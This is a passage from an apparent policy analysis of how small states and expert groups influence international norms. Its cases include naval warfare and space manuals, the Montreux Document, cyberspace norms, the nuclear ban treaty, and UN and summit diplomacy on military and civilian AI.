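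Navies could use the San Remo Manual immediately. Dahl writes that many national military manuals adopted its provisions, and the naval warfare chapter of Britain's 2004 manual draws heavily on it. San Remo therefore reached the fourth level of uptake, official rules. Adoption into national manuals matters because, as Dahl points out, an officer may regard an international manual as the opinion of distant academics but will read a national one as almost an order. A lecturer at the Norwegian Naval Academy told Dahl that the academy also trained cadets with the San Remo Manual.

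There is less evidence that the manual changed what navies do. In May 2010 Israeli commandos boarded ships that were trying to break Israel's blockade of Gaza, and killed nine people. An inquiry for the UN Human Rights Council and an Israeli government commission both judged the blockade by a test like the manual's. The UN inquiry found the blockade did disproportionate harm to civilians and was unlawful, while the Israeli commission found it lawful. The manual helped give them a common test, but they disagreed about the facts and how to weigh them.

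The manual's authority has also weakened. Its host institute began an update in 2019, and the US Naval War College held a conference on the revision that December, where its president called the manual "one of the most respected compilations of the law of naval warfare". But some of the experts found the update too slow and too restrictive, and left to write a competing text, the Newport Manual. A centre at the same college published it in 2023. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German professor who was among those who left, compares the two manuals in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*. The Newport experts reject San Remo's proportionality test for blockades and its claim that customary law forbids wanton damage to the marine environment. These are among the rules where the 1994 group went furthest beyond settled law, which suggests that a manual lasts longer when it restates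 existing law.

### Private military companies

In September 2007 guards from Blackwater, an American company working for the US State Department, killed at least 14 civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. Many people thought such companies operated outside the law. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) and the Red Cross had begun talks on the problem in early 2006, and the killings made those talks more urgent.

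The talks produced the Montreux Document in September 2008. According to FDFA's *The Montreux Document*, the text first sets out the existing legal duties of states that hire the companies, states where the companies work, and states where they are based. It then recommends good practices, such as licensing. It creates no new legal obligations.

Switzerland recruited many of the states that mattered. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Montreux Document on Private Military and Security Companies (PMSCs)* lists 17 original participants, including the United States and Britain, which hired many guards and were home to many of the companies. Iraq and Afghanistan, where many of the guards worked, also took part, as did China and France. Industry representatives and campaigners helped with the drafting. The United States had a practical reason to join, because it depended on contractors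 in two wars and needed to show that the law covered them.

Support has since grown to 61 states and three international organisations. A government can join by sending Switzerland a short diplomatic note, and DCAF, a Geneva centre that advises on the control of security forces, provides a template. The number of states rose from 17 to 46 in the first five years, but only 15 more have joined in the thirteen years since. The 61 states make up just under a third of UN members, slightly below Finnemore and Sikkink's tentative minimum for a tipping point.

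The Document is addressed to states. In November 2010, again with Swiss support, 58 companies signed a separate International Code of Conduct on matters such as the use of force, staff vetting and complaints. More than 700 companies had signed by 2013. That year companies, governments and campaigners founded an association to monitor compliance, but far fewer companies joined it. Members had to pay fees and accept outside scrutiny, whereas signing the code had required almost nothing of them.

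Buyers gave companies a stronger reason to join. The US State Department made membership of the association a condition of its main contracts for guarding diplomats, so companies that wanted this work had to accept the monitoring. Switzerland went further, passing a law that requires security companies working abroad from Swiss territory to sign the code. A Swiss official explains in FDFA's *The Montreux Document is more relevant today* that the law gained momentum after Aegis Defence Services, a British company, set up an office in Switzerland. The code thus became part of official rules, and some companies changed their procedures to comply, which is more effect than most expert texts have had on private companies.

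The Montreux Document did not solve the whole problem. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Shadow Report Launch* describes significant difficulties in carrying it out even after five years. A later Swissinfo article names weak national regulation as the main obstacle, and adds that no international rule forbids private military and security companies to take a direct part in fighting. Russia never joined, and the Wagner Group, a Russian company with close links to the state, fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. The Montreux Document and the code work best for companies that want Western government contracts, which Wagner did not need.

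Governments are now discussing a further UN instrument on the subject. According to DCAF, some worried at a session in April 2026 that parts of the proposal conflicted with their existing international obligations.

### The internet's "public core"

The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace had less success with most of its norms. The Dutch government launched it in 2017, and its first chair was Marina Kaljurand, a former foreign minister of Estonia. In 2019 its members proposed eight voluntary norms for states and other organisations, without claiming to restate existing law.

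Their best-known norm is that nobody should intentionally and substantially damage the general availability or integrity of the internet's "public core". The core consists of the systems that route data and translate names into addresses, the cryptography that secures them, and the cables that carry the traffic. The Dutch scholar Dennis Broeders proposed the idea in a 2015 report for the Dutch government's scientific advisory council.

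The Commission's wording is easy to trace through later texts. *Bridging the Geopolitical Divide in Cyber Governance* (Riveros Moreno de Tagle, 2025) notes that the Paris Call, a French-led declaration on cybersecurity from 2018, includes protection of the public core among its nine principles. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 gives the bloc's cybersecurity agency the task of helping governments with policies to protect the public core. One commissioner, Marietje Schaake, was a member of the European Parliament while it considered the law. The UN reports of 2021 leave out the term "public core", but they refer to infrastructure essential to the internet's "general availability or integrity", a phrase that all the major cyber powers accepted.

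The norm against attacking the core of the internet required little of governments. They all depend on a working internet, and the norm does not prevent their intelligence agencies from reading the traffic. Another of the Commission's norms, against tampering with products before they reach customers, could have restricted a technique that such agencies use. This difference probably explains much of the gap in uptake. Compliance with the first norm is also weak evidence of its influence, because no major power had wanted to bring down the core before the norm existed.

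However, the contrast with the other seven norms may be smaller than it looks. "Public core" is a distinctive phrase, so its influence is easy to trace. The Paris Call also covers election interference and retaliatory hacking by private organisations. The Commission addressed both subjects, but many other people were discussing them too, so its influence there is harder to identify.

Broader research also finds that expert groups influence debate more than decisions. *Non-State Actors and Norms of Responsible Behaviour in Cyberspace* (Eggenschwiler, 2020) examined nine cases, including the Commission and the second Tallinn group, and found that such groups had a discernible influence on discussions about norms. Eggenschwiler's *International Cybersecurity Norm Development* concludes that governments are still critical to making the norms.

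### Luxembourg and mining in space

Luxembourg, which has about half Estonia's population, made a proposal that matched what a great power already wanted. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to appropriate the Moon or other celestial bodies, but lawyers disagree about whether a company may own minerals it extracts there. In 2015 the US Congress passed a law supporting the right of American citizens to recover space resources commercially. Luxembourg followed in July 2017 with a law allowing companies to own such resources. It also bought a stake in Planetary Resources, an American company that hoped to mine asteroids, and lost about €12 million when the business failed.

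Luxembourg's law was the first of its kind in Europe, and *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) lists Japan and the United Arab Emirates among the countries that have since authorised space mining. But the United States had acted first, and any of these governments could have copied it. Luxembourg did not have to persuade any American officials, though it may have made the policy look less American.

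A group of experts in the Netherlands worked on international rules at the same time. In *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities*, Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková (2026) trace the group to a round table in The Hague in December 2014. The group formally began work in 2016 and adopted "Building Blocks" for an international framework in November 2019. Luxembourg and the Netherlands submitted these to the UN's legal subcommittee on outer space, where they became the core of several Western countries' positions.

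Smaller countries also helped get the subject onto the UN's agenda. Belgium proposed it in 2017, and Belgium and Greece suggested a working group in 2019. Some delegations replied that existing law was sufficient and that such a group could hinder innovation, but the subcommittee set one up in 2021.

The Building Blocks therefore reached the second level, use in negotiations, but critical states disagree about the content. Russia and China want to prevent first-come, first-served access to resources. Russia argues that extracted material should keep its international status, and China wants governments to supervise private companies closely. All seven outside organisations that sent comments to the working group were from the United States or Europe, so the expert contributions did not represent the wider disagreement.

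*Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), a July 2025 draft by the working group's chair and vice-chair, puts the word "exclusively" in brackets, showing that states had not agreed on whether the activities must be only peaceful. *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (Open Lunar Foundation, 2025) describes further disputes about how to share the benefits and even how to define "space resources". In April 2026 the chair, Steven Freeland, told delegates that the group was aiming for consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. Even if states reach consensus, the principles would only be recommendations.

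### Two manuals on military space

Freeland also co-edited one of two recent manuals on military activities in space. Governments were already wary of the subject. While Harvard's experts were writing their 2009 manual on air and missile warfare, a government they consulted asked them to leave out space warfare, and Dahl recalls that they agreed.

McGill University in Montreal led the first of the space projects. More than 80 experts spent six years writing 52 rules for peacetime and periods of tension, which McGill published in 2022. One rule forbids states to jam or fake another state's radio signals. In Breaking Defense's *New legal 'manual' on peacetime military space activities could aid norms drive* (2022), Ram Jakhu, the other editor, said that experts from Russia, China and the United States had agreed that principles such as non-intervention and self-defence apply in space. The first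 Tallinn group had no Russian or Chinese members. But Völkerrechtsblog's *Of Old Wisdoms and New Challenges* criticises the McGill project for having almost no contributors from the Global South.

The project's members presented the rules to a UN working group on space threats, but no government had endorsed them when they came out. An American official familiar with the work told Breaking Defense that the rules were "based on untested legal theory". A second volume, which will explain the rules, is still forthcoming, according to McGill University's *Manual on International Law Applicable to Military Uses of Outer Space*. Until it is published, military lawyers can't see the experts' reasoning.

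Some specialists had already started a separate project, the Woomera Manual. *Outer Space as a Military Operational Domain and 'The Law'* (von der Dunk, 2024), a lecture on the manual, attributes this project to dissatisfaction with McGill's focus on law as it should be. Chris Johnson, one of the McGill drafters, insisted that the group had been careful to restate only existing law. Experts who share this aim can therefore disagree about whether a text achieves it.

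Four universities in Australia, Britain and the United States sponsored the Woomera Manual, which came out in 2024 with 48 rules covering peace, crisis and war. Its editors tried to avoid McGill's problems by relying on treaties and on what states had said and done. Unlike the Tallinn groups, they did not record majority and minority views among the experts. One editor recounts in Just Security's *In the Woomera Manual, International Law Meets Military Space Activities* that the Dutch government sent a draft to interested states and invited them to The Hague in June 2022. Two dozen of the states most active in space attended, and the editors spent several more months dealing with their comments. The Dutch did not ask anyone to approve the text.

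Woomera was modelled on San Remo and Tallinn, but there is no clear sign yet that a government has adopted its rules. This may be mainly because it is less than three years old. Britain's manual drawing on San Remo appeared ten years after the original. States also have little experience of fighting in space, which leaves what von der Dunk calls "many gaps & uncertainties" in the law. Their lawyers may have less need for a handbook, and governments may prefer not to commit themselves before they know which operations they will want to carry out.

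### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

States, rather than experts, negotiated the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, with strong encouragement from campaigners and the Red Cross. It is still a useful comparison because it had broad support but almost no backing from critical states. In July 2017, 122 states voted for it, the Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations.

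The treaty entered into force in 2021. By 30 November 2026 it had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), which covered the opening of the treaty's first review conference. Only the 75 parties are fully bound. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states remain outside the treaty, along with NATO members such as Estonia and other allies that rely on US nuclear protection, including Japan, South Korea and Australia.

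The treaty is binding law for its parties, so it formally reached the fourth level. But the parties had no nuclear weapons to give up, and no nuclear-armed state has followed it. In October 2018 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council jointly declared that they would not join and that the treaty did not contribute to customary law. Even if a customary ban began to form, repeated objections like this could keep them from being bound by it.

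Supporters reply that the treaty works through stigma, which takes time. In their view, a ban makes a weapon look less legitimate. Citizens can then press allied governments to reject it, banks and pension funds may stop investing in its makers, and nuclear-armed governments eventually find it harder to defend. Supporters can point to the ban on chemical weapons in war, which the United States signed in 1925 and ratified only in 1975. One early sign came in January 2018, when ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees, announced that it would sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons, partly because a global treaty now aimed to eliminate them.

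Nine years is too short to disprove this argument, but the nuclear-armed states are so far moving in the opposite direction. The president of the UN General Assembly told the review conference that the world's stockpile of more than 12,000 warheads was likely to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the conference's declaration expressed alarm at increasing reliance on nuclear deterrence. Nuclear weapons are also more central to their owners' defence than gas or landmines were, so stigma would have to overcome a stronger interest. If an American ally gave up nuclear protection to join the treaty, that would be better evidence for the supporters' view than more signatures from states that never had that protection.

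The treaty can still achieve some things without the nuclear powers. The review conference agreed on an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, although Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) notes that it left long-term funding unresolved.

### What separates the cases

| Text | Sponsor | Did it restate existing law? | Did critical states take part? | Who had a practical use for it? | Highest level of uptake |
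|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Remo Manual (1994) | Private institute in Italy, with the Red Cross | Mostly | Experts from some of them did, as individuals | Navies and their lawyers | Official rules |
| Montreux Document (2008) | Switzerland and the Red Cross | Yes, and it added good practices | Yes, including the US, Britain and China, but not Russia | Governments that hire, host or license the companies | Endorsed by 61 states, with some effect on national rules |
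| Company code (2010) | Companies, with Swiss support | No, it added commitments for companies | The US and Britain supported it | Buyers of security services, and companies seeking contracts | Official rules, and followed by some companies |
| "Public core" norm (2017) | Dutch-backed commission | No | Not at first, but they later accepted similar wording | Diplomats looking for common ground | Endorsed, with a limited role in EU law |
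| Luxembourg's law (2017) and the Building Blocks (2019) | Luxembourg, and an expert group in The Hague | They rely on a disputed reading of a treaty | The US already agreed, but Russia and China object | Space companies and governments that want to attract them | Law in Luxembourg, and used in UN negotiations |
| McGill Manual (2022) | Canadian university | Its drafters say so, but critics disagree | Only individual experts | Few people so far | Discussed |
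| Woomera Manual (2024) | Four universities | Yes | About two dozen active space states commented | Military space lawyers, potentially | Discussed |
| Nuclear ban treaty (2017) | Non-nuclear states and campaigners | No | No nuclear-armed state did | Campaigners and affected communities | Binding on 75 states, but no nuclear-armed state follows it |

The texts with the most effect had users who could turn them into instructions. Naval lawyers needed a handbook for their officers, and the State Department needed conditions for its contracts. In both cases, someone with authority over the people concerned had a reason to use the text soon after it appeared. The nuclear ban treaty has users, but none of them controls nuclear weapons. The McGill and Woomera manuals may later find users with the necessary authority.

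Participation by critical states seems necessary for a norm to have a large effect on their conduct, but it doesn't guarantee one. The Woomera Manual received input from many of the main space powers and has still had little visible effect. The kind of participation also matters. A government commits itself politically by signing a text, but not by commenting on a draft or because one of its country's professors agrees to a rule.

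Restating existing law makes less difference to a norm's spread than the drafters of manuals often suppose. It helped San Remo and Montreux because governments could accept them without taking on new obligations. But the company code and the public core norm both spread despite going beyond existing law. Buyers demanded the company code, and the public core norm required little of powerful states. Woomera kept strictly to existing law and has not yet spread widely.

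The type of sponsor explains little about which norms spread. Private institutes and universities produced both San Remo and the marginal space manuals, and Dutch support helped both the public core norm and Woomera. Besides sponsoring a text, Switzerland worked on the subject for years, changed its own law and kept recruiting other countries. That fits the earlier finding that small states gain influence by concentrating on a few issues.

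### Evidence against the pattern

The oldest relevant case suggests that it may be too early to call any recent text a failure. In 1923, a commission of jurists appointed by governments drew up rules on air warfare. States never turned them into a treaty, yet Dahl considers them highly influential in the development of customary law. An observer in 1926, when the rules were about as old as Woomera is now, would probably have called them marginal.

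Case selection is a more serious problem. Researchers tend to study texts that became famous or provoked an argument, and collapsed projects leave little to study. Even Eggenschwiler's nine cases were all active enough to examine. If many forgotten manuals also restated the law and had willing military users, neither feature would explain San Remo's success.

Dahl's account offers a partial check because it includes some disappointing projects. San Remo's institute, which hosted the successful 1994 naval manual, produced a second manual in 2006 on civil wars and other conflicts not fought between states. Its rules were not especially controversial. But treaties covered such wars much less fully, the experts could not quickly settle basic questions, and the money ran out after three meetings. A small committee finished the text, which never gained the broad expert support of the 1994 manual.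 A 2024 manual on the use of force, led from two American universities, also ran out of money. So did the update of the San Remo naval manual, until the Norwegian Red Cross helped find new funds.

Of the 11 projects in Dahl's survey, 3 ran short of money, a cause of failure that none of the five questions directly covers. The true share is probably higher, since the survey leaves out projects that ended before producing a manual. Steady funding may matter as much as a well-chosen method, and a small state can provide it without controlling the text. Dahl helped write several of these texts and says their effect on conduct still needs research.

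Judgments about who had a "practical use" for a text are prone to hindsight. San Remo's users are easy to identify now that navies have adopted it, but in 1988 somebody might have thought the users of a manual on civil wars were just as easy to identify. A fairer test would list the potential users of new manuals before anyone knows the result, and include projects that are never finished. Woomera could be tested this way. If practical use is as important as these cases suggest, Woomera's rules should start to appear in national military manuals once armed forces regularly have to make decisions about attacking satellites. If armed forces make those decisions for years without using Woomera, despite its careful method and the Dutch consultation, the explanation will need revising.

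## What have small states achieved on military uses of AI?

Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, suggest targets and guide drones. Since 2023 small states have tried to influence these uses in two ways. The Netherlands, a borderline small state, started a series of summits at which governments endorse voluntary principles for all military AI. Austria, Costa Rica and others want a treaty that covers only autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention.

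The two efforts have mostly run separately. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warned in 2025 that states may be missing a chance to connect them.

### The summits on responsible military AI

The Dutch government held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. South Korea hosted the second and Spain the third.

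| Summit | Text | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Recommendations | 35 | No | No |

Both critical states supported the Hague text because it required little of them. It called for responsible use of military AI in line with international law, but it banned nothing and set no standard that could rule out a particular weapon. The Dutch did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier.

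The United States, which has the most advanced military AI, also used the Dutch-hosted summit to launch its own political declaration on military AI and autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

The Seoul text was more specific. It said, for instance, that humans should stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the text. It was probably not objecting to that idea, since Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed on it two months later.

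The number of endorsements fell by more than 40% at A Coruña, which the absence of the United States and China cannot explain. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitate. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves if their adversaries don't do the same. The change of administration in Washington in 2025 probably explains the American absence. China had dropped out earlier, when the text became more detailed.

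The Dutch also set up an expert commission, as they had for cyberspace. They announced the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain at the first summit, and Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank, ran its secretariat and had helped run the cyber commission's. The commission's report, *Responsible by Design*, came out in September 2025. Its central idea is that armed forces should build legal and ethical responsibility into an AI system from the start of development, instead of checking for it just before use. It also recommends keeping decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands.

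The report is little more than a year old, so it is too early to say whether defence ministries will use it. It did not stop support for the summits from falling. Less than five months after it appeared, the A Coruña text attracted the fewest signatures of any summit text.

The summits' most lasting result may be a UN resolution on AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea proposed. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution put the subject on the UN's agenda, so discussion there does not depend on finding a host for another summit.

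The voluntary route reached endorsement, one of the five levels of uptake, in 2023 and has since lost ground. There is little sign that it produced official rules in the most powerful states. The US Department of Defense updated its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, but that was a month before the first REAIM summit. There is also no public evidence that a major military stopped or changed an AI project because of a REAIM text.

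### From Costa Rica to the General Assembly

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty has separate protocols on weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons therefore began to build a majority elsewhere.

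Costa Rica, which has about five million people and abolished its army after a civil war in 1948, held the first regional conference in February 2023, a week after the Hague summit. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states backed the conference's final statement, the Belén Communiqué, which called for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument containing "prohibitions and regulations". Other regions held similar meetings over the next year.

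Austria brought these efforts together at a conference in Vienna in April 2024, which 144 states attended. The conference ended with a summary by the Austrian chair that states did not have to approve, so attending did not mean endorsing it. But the summary committed Austria and the states that associated themselves with it to work for a legal instrument.

Austria also led a series of General Assembly resolutions. It proposed the first one with 42 co-sponsors, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The sponsors of the 2025 draft included Kiribati, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Tonga, all among the world's smallest states.

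| Adopted | For | Against | Abstained | Some of the major military powers' votes | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | US for, Russia and India against, China abstained | Asked the Secretary-General to collect views and report |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | US for, Russia against | Set up talks in New York open to every UN member |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | US and Russia against | Urged the Geneva talks to finish their text with a view to negotiations |

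The totals for the last two come from the UN's records of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and its 2025 successor. In October 2026, a further resolution won 163 votes in committee, according to the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

These votes measure support for talking about the problem more than for a treaty. A government could vote for a report or two days of meetings without accepting any limit on its weapons. Even so, sponsors had to compromise. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, writes in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* that a few militarised states got the 2024 text cut back.

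Fewer governments want binding rules. Human Rights Watch counted more than 100 at the start of 2024, and news reports from November 2026 still put the number at around 100. The two counts may not use the same criteria, but they show no sign that support is spreading rapidly. The United States voted for the resolutions at first, but voted against them once they pointed towards negotiations.

### What the Geneva talks produced

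In 2023 the weapons convention's members asked a group of government experts to draft, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls this mandate "a carefully crafted formula". The wording let states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one work on the same text.

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that by March 2026 he was saying even non-binding elements were hard to agree on. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, delegations kept removing passages that somebody disliked, and Belgium warned against a "consensus spree" of deletions.

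The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Nearly 130 countries had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch (2026) judged the report "significantly watered down" but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiations. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Of these, 66 belonged to the convention, just over half of its 128 parties.

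The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, with Julien Thöni of Switzerland presiding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that members negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened in closed talks. By Thursday evening delegates had put its main provisions in square brackets to mark them as disputed. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol" and, after several more versions, an "instrument" that might or might not be binding. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still said that states would "negotiate" this instrument, which would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions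 and restrictions was gone.

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and parts of the account rest on what delegates said in the corridors. But the news agencies describe the same outcome. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and members will then decide whether it should be binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

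The American argument is hard to reconcile with the United States' decision not to sign a voluntary text in Spain nine months earlier. The United States evidently objects to more than the legal form.

Switzerland called the Geneva result a "significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a glass "half full or half empty" in Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The result makes some progress on the 2023 mandate, since the expert group must now draft an instrument and not only elements of one. But after twelve years, states had hoped for more. Russia and the United States can each still block the text, and can block it again when members decide on its legal status. Small states had supplied the expert group's chair, the conference president and much of the original proposal, but they could not override a veto.

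### Whose wording survived?

The Dutch popularized the phrase "AI in the military domain", which appeared in the name of the 2023 summit and then in the title of the 2024 UN resolution. The Netherlands helped write both, so the repetition is not surprising. Still, 159 governments voted for a resolution that used the Dutch framing, although the phrase only names a topic and does not restrict anyone.

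Wording that might have imposed restrictions was less successful. Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the demand for "meaningful human control" over weapons in 2013. Many small states took it up, and the Red Cross still uses it. The Geneva draft of early 2026 instead referred to "context appropriate human judgment and control". It kept "control" but replaced "meaningful" with "context appropriate", which is much closer to the standard in a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

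The difference matters because "meaningful" suggests a minimum that every weapon must meet, while "appropriate" lets the standard vary with the circumstances and leaves armed forces to judge them. Some states wanted the words to require even less. At the expert group's last session, Türkiye stated for the record that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards", according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

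The description of the weapons has a similar history. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The 2012 American directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The Red Cross had proposed slightly different wording, about applying force to targets. The resemblance between the *Rolling text* and the directive shows that the agreed description contained nothing unfamiliar to American lawyers, but it doesn't prove that anybody copied the directive, because definitions like these have been common for years.

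The phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" came closest to getting a demand of treaty supporters into the Geneva decision, but Russia would not accept it for autonomous weapons, and it was removed. The Belén Communiqué had asked for "prohibitions and regulations", and the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross jointly called for "prohibitions and restrictions" later in 2023. The phrase is not distinctive, because the convention's full title includes "Prohibitions or Restrictions", and it may have come from there. That makes its removal more striking, since the words describe the purpose of the whole convention.

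On nuclear weapons, the smaller states adopted wording from the great powers. The Seoul summit's statement on human control of nuclear weapons closely follows a commitment that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022. Other nuclear proposals supported by most states have met resistance. In 2025 a UN committee voted 118 to 9 for a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, with France and Russia voting against it, according to a United Nations summary.

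### Do numbers build a norm?

Supporters of talks open to every state think a large majority has value even without the main military powers. More than 60 UN members are outside the weapons convention, including countries where others may use autonomous weapons. The New York talks gave these members a say for the first time. A majority can also leave a blocked forum and write its own treaty, as the opponents of landmines did in 1997. Løvold concludes that states serious about the problem will now have to pursue rules elsewhere. On this view, such a treaty would stigmatise the weapons even for governments that did not join it.

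Sceptics reply that the countries developing these weapons would carry on, as nuclear-armed states have done since the nuclear ban treaty. Human Rights Watch itself listed China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye as investing heavily in military AI, and none of them voted for the 2023 resolution. Russia also argued that year that the resolution would undermine the weapons convention, according to a meeting report from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2023). Russia has an obvious interest in keeping the subject there, where it has a veto. Still, a rival treaty could give reluctant powers an excuse to abandon the Geneva talks, where Russia and the United States have at least accepted a common description of these weapons.

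The record since 2023 supports the sceptics' view of how critical states behave. Support for a treaty long ago passed one-third of states, the tentative threshold for a tipping point, but the United States has become more opposed. None of the seven governments that proposed negotiations in November is a leading military AI power. The resolutions have not visibly slowed the weapons either. Activists told the Associated Press that in a few places, though not yet widely, armed forces have already used drones that can strike independently.

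But the comparison with nuclear weapons is too pessimistic in one respect. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, while many could add autonomous targeting to cheap drones. A treaty with 100 members would therefore bind many states that might otherwise buy or build such weapons. It could also shrink the export market, even if Russia and the United States never joined.

Landmines are a closer parallel, but only a partly encouraging one. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, and a mine injury is easy to recognise. But whether a drone's operator or its software chose the target may depend on a setting that leaves no trace in the wreckage. Treaty members would therefore find it harder to show that someone had broken the rules, and public criticism would be less effective. The five countries that recently left the mine ban because of Russia would also have strong reasons to avoid a new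 treaty. Al-Monitor noted that In den Bosch's talks were already taking place against the background of those withdrawals.

So far the treaty campaign has reached the second level of uptake and part of the third. Delegates in Geneva negotiated over its proposals, and about 100 states endorse the general aim of binding rules. No treaty on autonomous weapons exists, and no major military power has publicly given up such a weapon because of the campaign. The voluntary route once had broader support among major military powers, with both the United States and China backing it, but its text would hardly have constrained either country.

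If the supporters start a separate treaty and South Korea, Türkiye or another large arms exporter joins it, that would be strong evidence that the majority had begun to change what producers do.

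## What have small states achieved in civilian talks on AI?

Governments mostly discuss civilian AI separately from weapons, and small states hold several leading positions in the civilian talks. Costa Rica helped lead the UN negotiations that created a new forum, Estonia co-chaired the forum's first meeting, and Switzerland will host the next global AI summit. Singapore has written guidance that its neighbours have used.

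These positions don't necessarily make AI safer, and often aren't mainly meant to. Many governments come to the talks wanting access to AI and help using it to develop their economies. Host countries may also hope to attract business. A country can achieve all these aims without frontier developers becoming any more careful.

### Leading the UN negotiations

In September 2024 the UN's members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on how to govern it, but left the details to later negotiations. That November the president of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead those negotiations (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations*, 2025). Only Costa Rica is a small state, since Spain has nearly ten times as many people.

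The two ambassadors, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor Gómez Hernández, controlled the draft. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* lists an outline in February 2025, a first full draft in March and three revisions by late June. On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent out a fourth revision under a "silence procedure", meaning the text would count as agreed unless a delegation objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August.

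The resolution settled a dispute about who would choose the panel's experts. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that many Western governments wanted an independent panel chosen on merit, while many developing countries wanted states to have more say. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends 40 experts after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. They serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

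The Spanish foreign ministry later called the two ambassadors' leadership "key to reaching the consensus". It was praising its own diplomat, but five months of redrafting suggest that agreement was not automatic. Still, the ambassadors were carrying out a decision that governments had already made. They also needed consensus, which limited what the text could demand, and CSIS describes the result as a "minimum common denominator". The panel's reports may not prescribe policy, the Dialogue lasts no more than two days a year, and neither body may deal with military AI.

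Even this modest text lost the support of the United States, the most important critical state, which had not blocked consensus in August. A month later, the day before the Dialogue's formal launch, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China, by contrast, strongly supported a global framework.

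### The first Global Dialogue

The resolution requires two chairs for each Dialogue, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The president of the General Assembly appoints them.

| Stage | Chairs | Their task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations, January to August 2025 | Costa Rica and Spain | Agree how the panel and the Dialogue would work | Resolution adopted by consensus |
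| First Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | El Salvador and Estonia | Choose the main topics and write a summary | 18-page summary |
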